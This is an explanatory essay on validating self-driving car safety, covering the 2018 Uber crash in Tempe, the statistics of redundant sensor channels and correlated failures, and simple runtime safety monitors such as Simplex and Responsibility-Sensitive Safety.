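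This is an example of a boundary sweep, in which a tester changes a condition step by step until the part fails. If a detector works at noon and fails in complete darkness, she can test the light level halfway between, then keep halving the range that contains the boundary. Ten tests narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. This works only if the detector fails everywhere below a certain light level and nowhere above it. Inception-v3's isolated mistake shows that failures can appear in the middle of a range where the part otherwise works. Halving the range would almost certainly miss such a failure, so testers also need to test points spread throughout it.

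Combining conditions quickly increases the number of tests. Ten levels each of light, rain, distance, speed, clothing and angle make a million combinations. A computer can run a detector on a million rendered images, but driving a real car at a dummy a million times, at five minutes a test, would take nine and a half years without a break. The rendered images have to be realistic enough to put the boundary in the right place, so it makes sense to test a few combinations near it on the track.

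### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

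| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and nowhere in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
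| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's car would have done extremely well on a test that measured only detection distance. It was travelling at 44 mph when it detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Even with both limits, the car could have stopped in about 41 metres, with more than 60 to spare.

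The car lost that margin because its software did not detect that she was crossing. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the previous positions, which over a second or two would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It had no built-in goal of crossing the road for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so even if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her crossing only by classifying her consistently and tracking her movement.

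With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would require harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in this situation, to allow time to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. If the danger remained after that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

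### What tests of the parts might have found

Tests of the tracker and the braking logic could probably have exposed both problems before the crash. This is a judgement, not an NTSB finding, and such tests are easier to think of after learning how the woman died.

An engineer could have tested the tracker by giving it a series of positions for an object crossing the road at walking pace, and changing the object's label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" halfway. The tracker should have kept predicting that the object would cross, but given its design, it would have failed as soon as the label changed. This test requires no car, road or pedestrian. The engineer would have had to think of changing the label, but the labels changed so often in Tempe that Uber could probably have found similar changes in its recordings.

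She could also have tested the case of a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard, because it trained its operators with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

For the braking logic, the engineer could have simulated an obstacle that required harder braking than the limits allowed, with no response from the operator. The test would have shown one second without emergency braking, followed by an alert and a gentle slowdown. Working through the rules would also have shown that the software would rarely brake hard in an emergency unless the obstacle had moved out of the way. If the car could not stop in time at the start of the second, it would usually be even less able to stop at the end of it, when it was about 20 metres closer.

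But the braking logic would have passed a test against Uber's own specification, because Uber had deliberately added the delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The engineer would have needed a different criterion to fail the logic, such as requiring the car to reduce its impact speed if the operator does nothing. If the car had braked as hard as the road allowed when it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, it would have hit the woman at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

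Driving had not exposed these problems clearly enough for Uber to fix them, even though its fleet had already travelled the route about 50,000 times. Attentive operators may have masked the weakness by taking over whenever someone crossed the road. Uber's records of earlier crashes and incidents also gave little indication of it. In 33 of the 37 that occurred in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car, and the only two that involved pedestrians were cases of vandalism.

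After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, allow for jaywalking and brake without the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. In the simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and avoided the collision by braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests the faults were repairable, but because Uber made several changes at once, the simulation does not show how much each contributed.

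Volvo also simulated whether the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off when its own software was driving, would have helped. It ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and crossing angles for the pedestrian. The factory system avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so this tested the braking but not the detection of a person in dark clothes at night. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

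Uber had switched off the factory system partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and partly because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Testing either system alone would not have revealed these conflicts.

Tests of the software also could not have shown that the operator would not be watching the road. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react.

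The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to plan for people's attention drifting when they monitor automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera in the car recorded where the operator was looking, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation.

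## When does testing the parts reduce the testing of the whole?

Tests of the parts can replace most of the test driving of the whole car if engineers know how the parts' failure rates combine into the car's failure rate. This reduces driving the most when parts do the same job and fail independently, but independence is hard to prove. Finding a weak part early is worthwhile even if the makers still have to drive the whole car as far as before.

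### Two channels and a square root

Suppose a car has a camera detector and a radar detector, and brakes if either of them finds a pedestrian. A detection failure then leads to a collision only if both detectors miss her. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and they fail independently, both miss once in 100 million encounters. More generally, for the pair to fail with probability *p*, each detector needs a failure probability of only √*p*.

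By the 3/*N* rule, a tester would need about 300 million encounters without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that the pair meets this target. To show that one channel misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, she needs about 37,000 encounters. This is more than the 30,000 the rule would give, because either test could give a wrong result and so each has to reach 97.5% confidence. The two tests together take 74,000 encounters, about 4,000 times fewer than the direct test. If the target becomes 100 times stricter, the direct test needs 100 times as many encounters, while the separate tests need only 10 times as many.

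*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same argument using human drivers as the benchmark. It puts the probability of a human crash at about 2 in 100,000. Two independent sensing systems, each only as good as a human, would fail together about four times in 10 billion. It also points out that the overlapping sensors on most automated cars are not independent.

The reduction in testing applies only to tasks that both channels can do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes earlier work on "incomplete" redundancy, in which each sensor captures a different subset of the information the car needs. It concludes that engineers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of counting sensors. For example, a radar can measure the distance to a school bus but cannot detect whether its red lights are flashing.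 Only the camera can do that, so it has to meet the full target alone.

### Mobileye's argument

A car that brakes when either detector reports something also brakes for the false alarms of both. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a majority vote instead in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Three subsystems each classify the situation as safe or dangerous, and the car treats it as safe if at least two classify it as safe.

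The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each misses with probability at most *p*, and any two miss together with probability at most *cp*². There are three possible pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3*cp*². False alarms can also be dangerous if the car brakes hard in front of another. The same reasoning gives a bound of 3*cp*² for them, so the probability of either kind of mistake is at most 6*cp*².

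The factor *c* allows for some dependence. It is 1 if the subsystems fail independently, and 100 if two of them fail together 100 times as often as independent ones would.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours. Checking this directly would take about a billion hours of driving, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If the subsystems' mistakes are nearly independent (*c* close to 1), each subsystem can make a mistake about once in 100,000 hours, so they conclude that about 100,000 hours of data can replace the billion. The amount of data needed grows with the square root of *c*, so a *c* of 100 would multiply it by ten.

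Their argument for a small *c* rests on the physics of the sensors, not on measurements. Radar works well in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the camera would tend to miss objects while the lidar would tend to report objects that aren't there. They leave the case of the child behind a parked van to the planner, which has to drive cautiously where the sensors cannot see.

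Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument. It has built one car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and plans to combine the two systems in its product. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a marketing page, claims that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for rival designs that merge the sensor data earlier. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) gave the figure for rival designs as millions of hours. In describing its safety method, the company multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing a critical object, which amounts to setting *c* to 1.

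None of these publications reports how often both channels miss the same object, although a company with separate test fleets is well placed to measure this. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. That is unlikely, but a single event, such as falling into water, can disable both phones.

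### Multiplying a frequent event by a rare one

Engineers can also reduce testing without a second channel. If a harmful failure always follows a more frequent event, they can estimate how often the event happens and how often it leads to the failure, then multiply the two. Betschinske and colleagues discuss an emergency-braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The system brakes this way only after its software wrongly predicts a collision and its decision logic acts on the prediction.

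Suppose the makers want to show that the system brakes without reason less than once in 10 million km. A direct test would take 30 million km. Instead, they drive 100,000 km and count 100 false predictions, so the true rate is unlikely to exceed 122 per 100,000 km. The system then meets the target if it brakes after fewer than about one in 12,000 false predictions. To show this, they need about 45,000 false predictions that did not lead to braking.

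At one false prediction every 1,000 km, the makers would have to drive 45 million km to collect 45,000 false predictions, which is further than the direct test. The method saves driving only if the false predictions come from another source. One proposal is to run the current software on recordings from earlier generations of cars. If these recordings supply all 45,000, the makers need only 100,000 km of new driving, 1/300 of the direct test. They must also show that the old recordings cause the same kinds of false prediction as new driving would, and Betschinske and colleagues say that this still needs research.

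Vaicenavicius and colleagues similarly assess the car and the road separately. In their example, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If a survey finds less than one obstacle per 100 km, and the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, the car meets the target. They call such requirements sufficient conditions because a part that meets its condition guarantees the result for the whole, given what engineers know about the rest of the system.

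Testing the detector would take about 3,700 obstacles without a miss. A car would have to drive 370,000 km to encounter that many, but a tester can put obstacles in front of it. Ordinary cars can survey how often obstacles appear on the road, and the survey is still valid if the makers replace the detector. The detector's results are also still valid if the makers move to roads with twice as many obstacles, but it then has to miss fewer than one obstacle in 2,000.

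The drawback of this approach is that it is pessimistic. It makes a worst-case assumption about repeated misses, so it counts only the detector's most reliable single look at the obstacle, however many looks it gets.

Giving a single perception system its own target may also do little to reduce testing. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) takes 100,000 hours between failures as the human level and calculates that a car meant to match it can tolerate one safety-relevant perception miss every 20,000 hours, which is only five times easier than the target for the whole car. As an illustration, the researchers ran a lidar detector on 84 minutes of recordings and found three such misses. They expected a real car with several sensors to do much better, but that again depends on the sensors not missing the same things.

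### What ISO 26262 allows

ISO 26262 lets designers split a safety requirement between redundant elements without calculating a square root. It rates requirements from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Designers can split a D requirement into two B requirements, or into a C and an A, if the elements meet the condition of sufficient independence that Sari and Reuss describe.

The ratings determine how rigorously engineers have to specify, review and test each element, so two B ratings do not multiply into a D the way two probabilities multiply. The split reduces the work on the separate elements, but engineers still have to integrate them to the original D standard. The original target for random hardware failures also still applies to the whole.

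A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers sensors and algorithms that perform badly without malfunctioning. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it allows makers to set a separate test target for each redundant channel, provided the channels share no failure modes or the statistical model accounts for any dependence between them. They warn that checking this requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals, because a simplified description can hide a shared weakness.

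### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs would fail independently if different people wrote them. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence system, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

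Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when only about 130 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent.

Redundancy still helped. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three versions would have failed about 37 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently.

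In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why separately developed versions of a program can fail together. Programmers who work separately can still find the same situations difficult. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails in a particular situation. The probability that one version fails is the average of θ over all situations, and the probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ². The average of θ² equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Two versions therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every situation is equally difficult.

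Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each channel fails in a tenth of those and never elsewhere. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million situations. But in a hard situation, both fail with probability 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100. Since only 1% of situations are hard, the channels fail together once in 10,000 situations, 100 times as often as the square-root argument assumes. This happens even though neither channel affects the other or contains code copied from it.

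Berk and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues review, derive requirements for individual sensors from a requirement for the whole perception system. They use a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependent errors. In this model, the probability of an error varies from case to case, as θ does.

### How a small correlation uses up the saving

Another measure of dependence is the correlation ρ between two channels' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When each channel fails with a small probability *q*, both fail with a probability of about ρ*q* + *q*². As the channels improve, *q*² shrinks much faster than ρ*q*, so even a small correlation eventually accounts for most joint failures.

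The table shows the effect on the earlier example, in which the pair may miss one pedestrian in 100 million and a direct test takes 300 million encounters.

| Correlation | Each channel may miss one in | Encounters needed for both tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 74,000 | 4,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 750,000 | 400-fold |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 7.4 million | 40-fold |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 74 million | 4-fold |
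| 0.6 | 60 million | 440 million | None |

In the example with hard situations, the correlation is about 0.1. Industrial safety engineers commonly allow for common causes in a similar way, by assuming that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures, called the beta factor, also disables the other channel. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a scoring method that gives redundant sensors a beta factor between 1% and 10%. Those two values have almost the same effect as correlations of 0.01 and 0.1, so the saving would be 40-fold at 1% and 4-fold at 10%.

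*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images it would take to prove that a driverless car's perception system is safe enough. On the paper's most favourable assumptions, direct proof would take 1.5 trillion images. With two independent channels, it would take 52 million, which would cost about €40 million to label at the paper's lowest price estimate. If the channels had a correlation of 0.01, it would take 37 billion images and cost about €29 billion.

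They then measured the correlation between the errors of two small image-recognition networks in each experiment, using handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the networks shared the same training images, structure and method of setting initial weights. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using separate training images lowered them somewhat, but changing the structure or the method of setting initial weights had almost no effect.

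Five networks trained separately on the letters were all wrong at once about 4% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened only a few times in a million. Separate training is therefore not enough to make errors independent. These are early results from simple networks that all looked at the same pictures, so they do not show how a camera and a radar would behave.

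Proving that the correlation is low also takes a lot of testing. To avoid most of the direct testing, a tester has to show that the correlation is no larger than about √*p*. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even if the true correlation is zero, this takes about 2.7/*p* observations of both channels together, compared with 3/*p* for the direct test. A correlation this small shows up only in joint failures, which are also what the direct test counts. The tester therefore needs some reason other than the test results to expect independence.

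### Cameras and lidar on real roads

The most obvious reason for lower correlation between channels is that they use different physics. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated this by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.24, but each network was also less accurate. They estimated from the lowest correlations in their experiments that redundancy could reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

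Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. The table is calculated from their counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
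|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two sensors complement each other. For example, 17% of the traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, and 24% of the trucks only by the lidar detector. But at every distance, both missed the same object more often than independent detectors would have. Distance is a shared difficulty of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described, and the correlation between misses is much lower at close range, where distance matters less.

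These miss rates are far higher than the chance that a car will fail to see something and hit it, because Cao and colleagues counted every labelled object in single frames, including distant ones that posed no danger. They also did not test radar, which is important to Mobileye's argument, and a different pair of detectors would give different numbers.

It is also unclear how these results extrapolate to better detectors. For objects under 10 metres away, both detectors miss the same object 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent, so *c* is 1.8. Suppose future detectors each miss only one nearby object in 10,000. If *c* stays at 1.8, both will miss about 1.8 objects in 100 million, and testing them separately will still require about 3,000 times less testing than testing them together. If the correlation stays at 0.16 instead, both will miss about 1,600 in 100 million,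 and separate testing will reduce the amount of testing only about 2.5-fold.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how the detectors improve. If better training reduces misses by the same proportion in every situation, *c* stays the same. If it eliminates the easy mistakes but leaves cases where neither sensor receives a useful signal, a growing share of the remaining misses will be joint ones. Engineers could test this by running several generations of detectors on the same recordings and checking whether *c* rises as the miss rates fall.

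Using sensors that rely on different physics also does not protect against every common cause of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, lidar and radar, including calibration faults, software faults and faults with several causes. It cites separate studies of how heat disturbs the calibration of lidar and of radar. A hot day might therefore degrade both, even though lidar uses light and radar uses radio waves.

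### Making the channels differ on purpose

Engineers can also choose designs that tend to fail in different situations. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. If one method tends to fail where the other does well, the pair can fail together less often than independent channels would. For example, a camera that fails only in low sun and a radar that fails only in tunnels never fail together. In principle, deliberate diversity could reduce the testing of the whole by as much as independence would, or more.

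In practice, it has recovered much less. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks with a penalty for making the same mistake. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation from about 0.7 to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, separate tests in the example above would still take more encounters than the direct test. A much stronger penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but partly because the networks made many more mistakes. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

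Both networks in that experiment received the same images, so neither could use information that the other lacked. Channels with different sensors, training data and methods can differ more, and pairing a complex channel with a monitor simple enough to have no faults would increase diversity further. But the engineers still need evidence that the difficulties are different, and they cannot get a value for *c* from a design review.

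### Testing where both channels struggle

A tester who knows which conditions are hard for both channels can test the channels together in those conditions, without assuming that they fail independently there. Suppose dense fog is the only shared difficulty and is present in one encounter in 1,000. The target for the pair is still one missed pedestrian in 100 million, and the tester allows half of those misses in fog and half elsewhere.

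In fog, the pair may then miss one pedestrian in 200,000, and showing this takes about 820,000 joint tests. Outside fog, about 58,000 tests of each channel are enough if the channels fail independently. The total is under a million encounters, about 300 times fewer than the direct test. This preserves much more of the reduction in testing than the correlations in the experiments would suggest. The test in fog also measures joint failures directly.

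No one is likely to have recordings of 820,000 pedestrians in dense fog, so the tester would have to create most of them. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds faults to recorded data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. To test two channels together, she would have to give both the same fog, at a realistic density for each sensor. If the simulated fog degrades the radar less than real fog would, the pair will look safer than it is. She also has to know how common fog is, because if it is twice as common as she thought, the pair will miss twice as many pedestrians in fog as she expected.

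Testing the parts separately outside fog still requires their errors to be independent. Gottschalk and colleagues checked for independence by sorting their images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation between the networks' errors was between 0.23 and 0.45, lower than for the images as a whole. In the most confident group it was close to 1, so the few mistakes there were nearly always shared. If a camera and a radar behaved the same way, separate tests outside fog would not reduce the amount of testing needed.

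The tester may also have overlooked a condition that makes both detectors more likely to fail. Suppose one pedestrian in a million is lying in the road, and both detectors always miss people in that position. This alone would make the pair fail 100 times as often as the target allows. Yet 58,000 ordinary encounters would have only about a 6% chance of including such a person.

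## Can a simple safety monitor vouch for a system that cannot be verified?

Camera and radar detectors are too complex for anyone to prove that they have no faults, so engineers have to worry about situations in which both fail. A monitor can be much simpler because it only checks whether the car is about to do something dangerous and doesn't have to drive it. It might therefore have no faults at all. With good evidence of that, engineers could rely on the monitor without showing that its failures are independent of the main system's. But the evidence would cover only the rule that the monitor applies, and the monitor would still depend on accurate information about where pedestrians are.

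### How a monitor takes over

The basic design has three steps:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as holding the car's speed.
2. The monitor checks whether the command would break a safety condition.
3. If the command passes, it goes through unchanged. If it fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over and, for example, brakes.

Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety condition has to account for what happens next. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in states from which the fallback can still recover.

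The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. Lui Sha, one of its developers, set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing any items. A simple check then shows whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is,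 because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

A monitor usually cannot tell whether a steering or braking command is correct in this sense. Sha proposes accepting any command that leaves the system within the fallback's limits. In his example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated new controller for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses methods from the older 747. While the normal controller is in use, the plane should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

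The design also helps with software updates because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. They add that a monitor is meant to increase confidence in a system's safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller itself.

### A following distance with a proof

The Mobileye paper that proposed a majority vote among sensing subsystems also contains a rule simple enough for a monitor. In their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express five common-sense driving rules mathematically, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

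They start from the worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind speeds up throughout its response time, then brakes at only the minimum rate that the rule requires. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed and *ρ* is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during that time and then brakes by at least *b*, while the front car brakes by at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which adds to the room available.

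Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The response time is half a second, *a* is 3 metres per second squared, *b* is 6 and *B* is 8. The rear car covers 7.3 metres before braking and 19.7 metres while braking, and the front car covers 12.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 15 metres. A monitor would let the planner's commands through while the gap was larger than this, and would require braking within half a second once the gap fell below it.

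Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, if their assumptions hold. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car responds as the rule requires, and the formula sets the safe gap so that this response is just enough to prevent a collision. The rear car then either regains a safe gap or stops. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe during the journey. With several cars nearby, the monitor can calculate a limit for each one and apply the strictest.

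The proof depends on the numbers in the formula being accurate. The table shows how changing one of them changes the minimum gap.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 15 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 17 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 25 m |
| The response takes a full second | 27 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 27 m |

If the rear car stays 15 metres behind and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car could hit it at about 19 km/h. Designers could avoid this by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally if every car made that assumption. They want regulators to choose the values to assume.

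The model is meant to ensure that the car does not cause accidents. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

The proof also assumes that the measured speeds and gap are correct. If the perception system overestimates the front car's speed by 10%, the monitor will accept a gap of 12.5 metres when it should require 15. If the perception system misses the front car, the monitor has no gap to check and will let the planner accelerate.

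### Multiplying by the chance of a fault

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much a simple second channel can add to the case for a complex one. Littlewood's interest in the problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were correct. Its makers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

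Let *p* be the probability that the primary system fails on a given demand, and *q* the probability that the secondary system has any fault that could make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume that, in the worst case, such a fault makes the secondary system fail every time the primary does. Both systems then fail only if the primary fails on this demand and the secondary has such a fault, so the probability that both fail is at most *p* × *q*. If *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 100, that probability is at most one in 100,000.

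Here *q* is the probability that the secondary system has a fault, not the rate at which it fails, so this multiplication differs from the one that went wrong for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. Two complex channels tend to fail together because some situations are hard for both. But whether the secondary system has a fault does not depend on the situation, so learning that it has one does not help predict whether the primary will fail on a particular demand. The fault may well cause failures in exactly the situations where the primary system fails, but the worst-case assumption already allows for that.

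This greatly reduces the testing needed. By the 3/*N* rule, showing directly that the pair fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. Showing that the primary system fails less than once in 1,000 takes only about 3,000. A new release of the primary software would need another 3,000 failure-free demands, but the evidence about the secondary system would still hold.

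However, one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. The pair never fails if the secondary system is perfect, but could fail as often as once in 1,000 demands if it is imperfect. Every car in a driverless fleet would carry the same monitor, so a *q* of one in 100 means a 1% chance that all the monitors are faulty.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to monitors for continuously running systems. They note that aviation guidelines already allow something similar. A system that needs level A, the most demanding assurance level, can consist of a main channel at level C and a monitor at level A.

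### What could support "possibly perfect"

"Perfect" here means only that the channel never has a critical failure, though it may still have minor faults such as a slow display or an untidy log. Littlewood and Rushby suggest three kinds of evidence for perfection: a safety condition written in formal logic and shown to capture what matters, a mathematical proof that the software satisfies it, and tests that reveal no failures. If a test reveals a failure, the claim of perfection is false and the makers have to replace the whole channel. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers another kind of evidence, the operating record of similar earlier systems.

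The following-distance rule is a good candidate for such a proof because it is one short formula, but a pedestrian detector is not, because nobody can define in formal logic what a pedestrian looks like.

Choosing a number for *q* is harder. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but they admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. Engineers can check a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 by running the system, but they can't check a claimed 1% chance of imperfection by running a single monitor.

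### When doubts about both channels go together

The bound assumes that the assessor knows *p* and *q*. In practice she is unsure of both, and a single discovery may change her estimates of both. If the main system fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, she may suspect that the monitor's developers misunderstood it too.

Suppose she is 90% sure that the developers understood the hazard. If they did, she puts *p* at one in 10,000 and *q* at one in 1,000. If they misunderstood it, she puts *p* at one in 100 and *q* at one in two. She should multiply *p* by *q* in each case and then take the weighted average, which gives one failure in 2,000 demands. If she averaged first, she would get about 0.0011 for *p* and about 0.05 for *q*, and multiplying those gives about one failure in 18,000 demands. That would treat her doubts about *p* and *q* as unrelated and make the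 system look nine times safer than she has reason to believe.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by including a probability *C* that something undermines both channels, such as a wrong requirement, and assuming that the system always fails when that happens. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*. With a *C* of one in 100,000 and the earlier values for the channels, the result is about two in 100,000.

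Improving the channels soon stops helping. If *p* and *q* were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that one could read their result as a warning against claims of extreme reliability.

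Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) offer another way round the problem in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *p* is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *q* is too, she can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This works even if her doubts are related. But it leaves open how bad the system might be in the remaining 15% of cases, so it gives no overall probability of failure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues still treat dependent beliefs as an open issue in this line of work in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

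### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

The clearest evidence that monitors save lives comes from fighter aircraft, where the pilot is the main controller and cannot be verified. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the plane's path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014.

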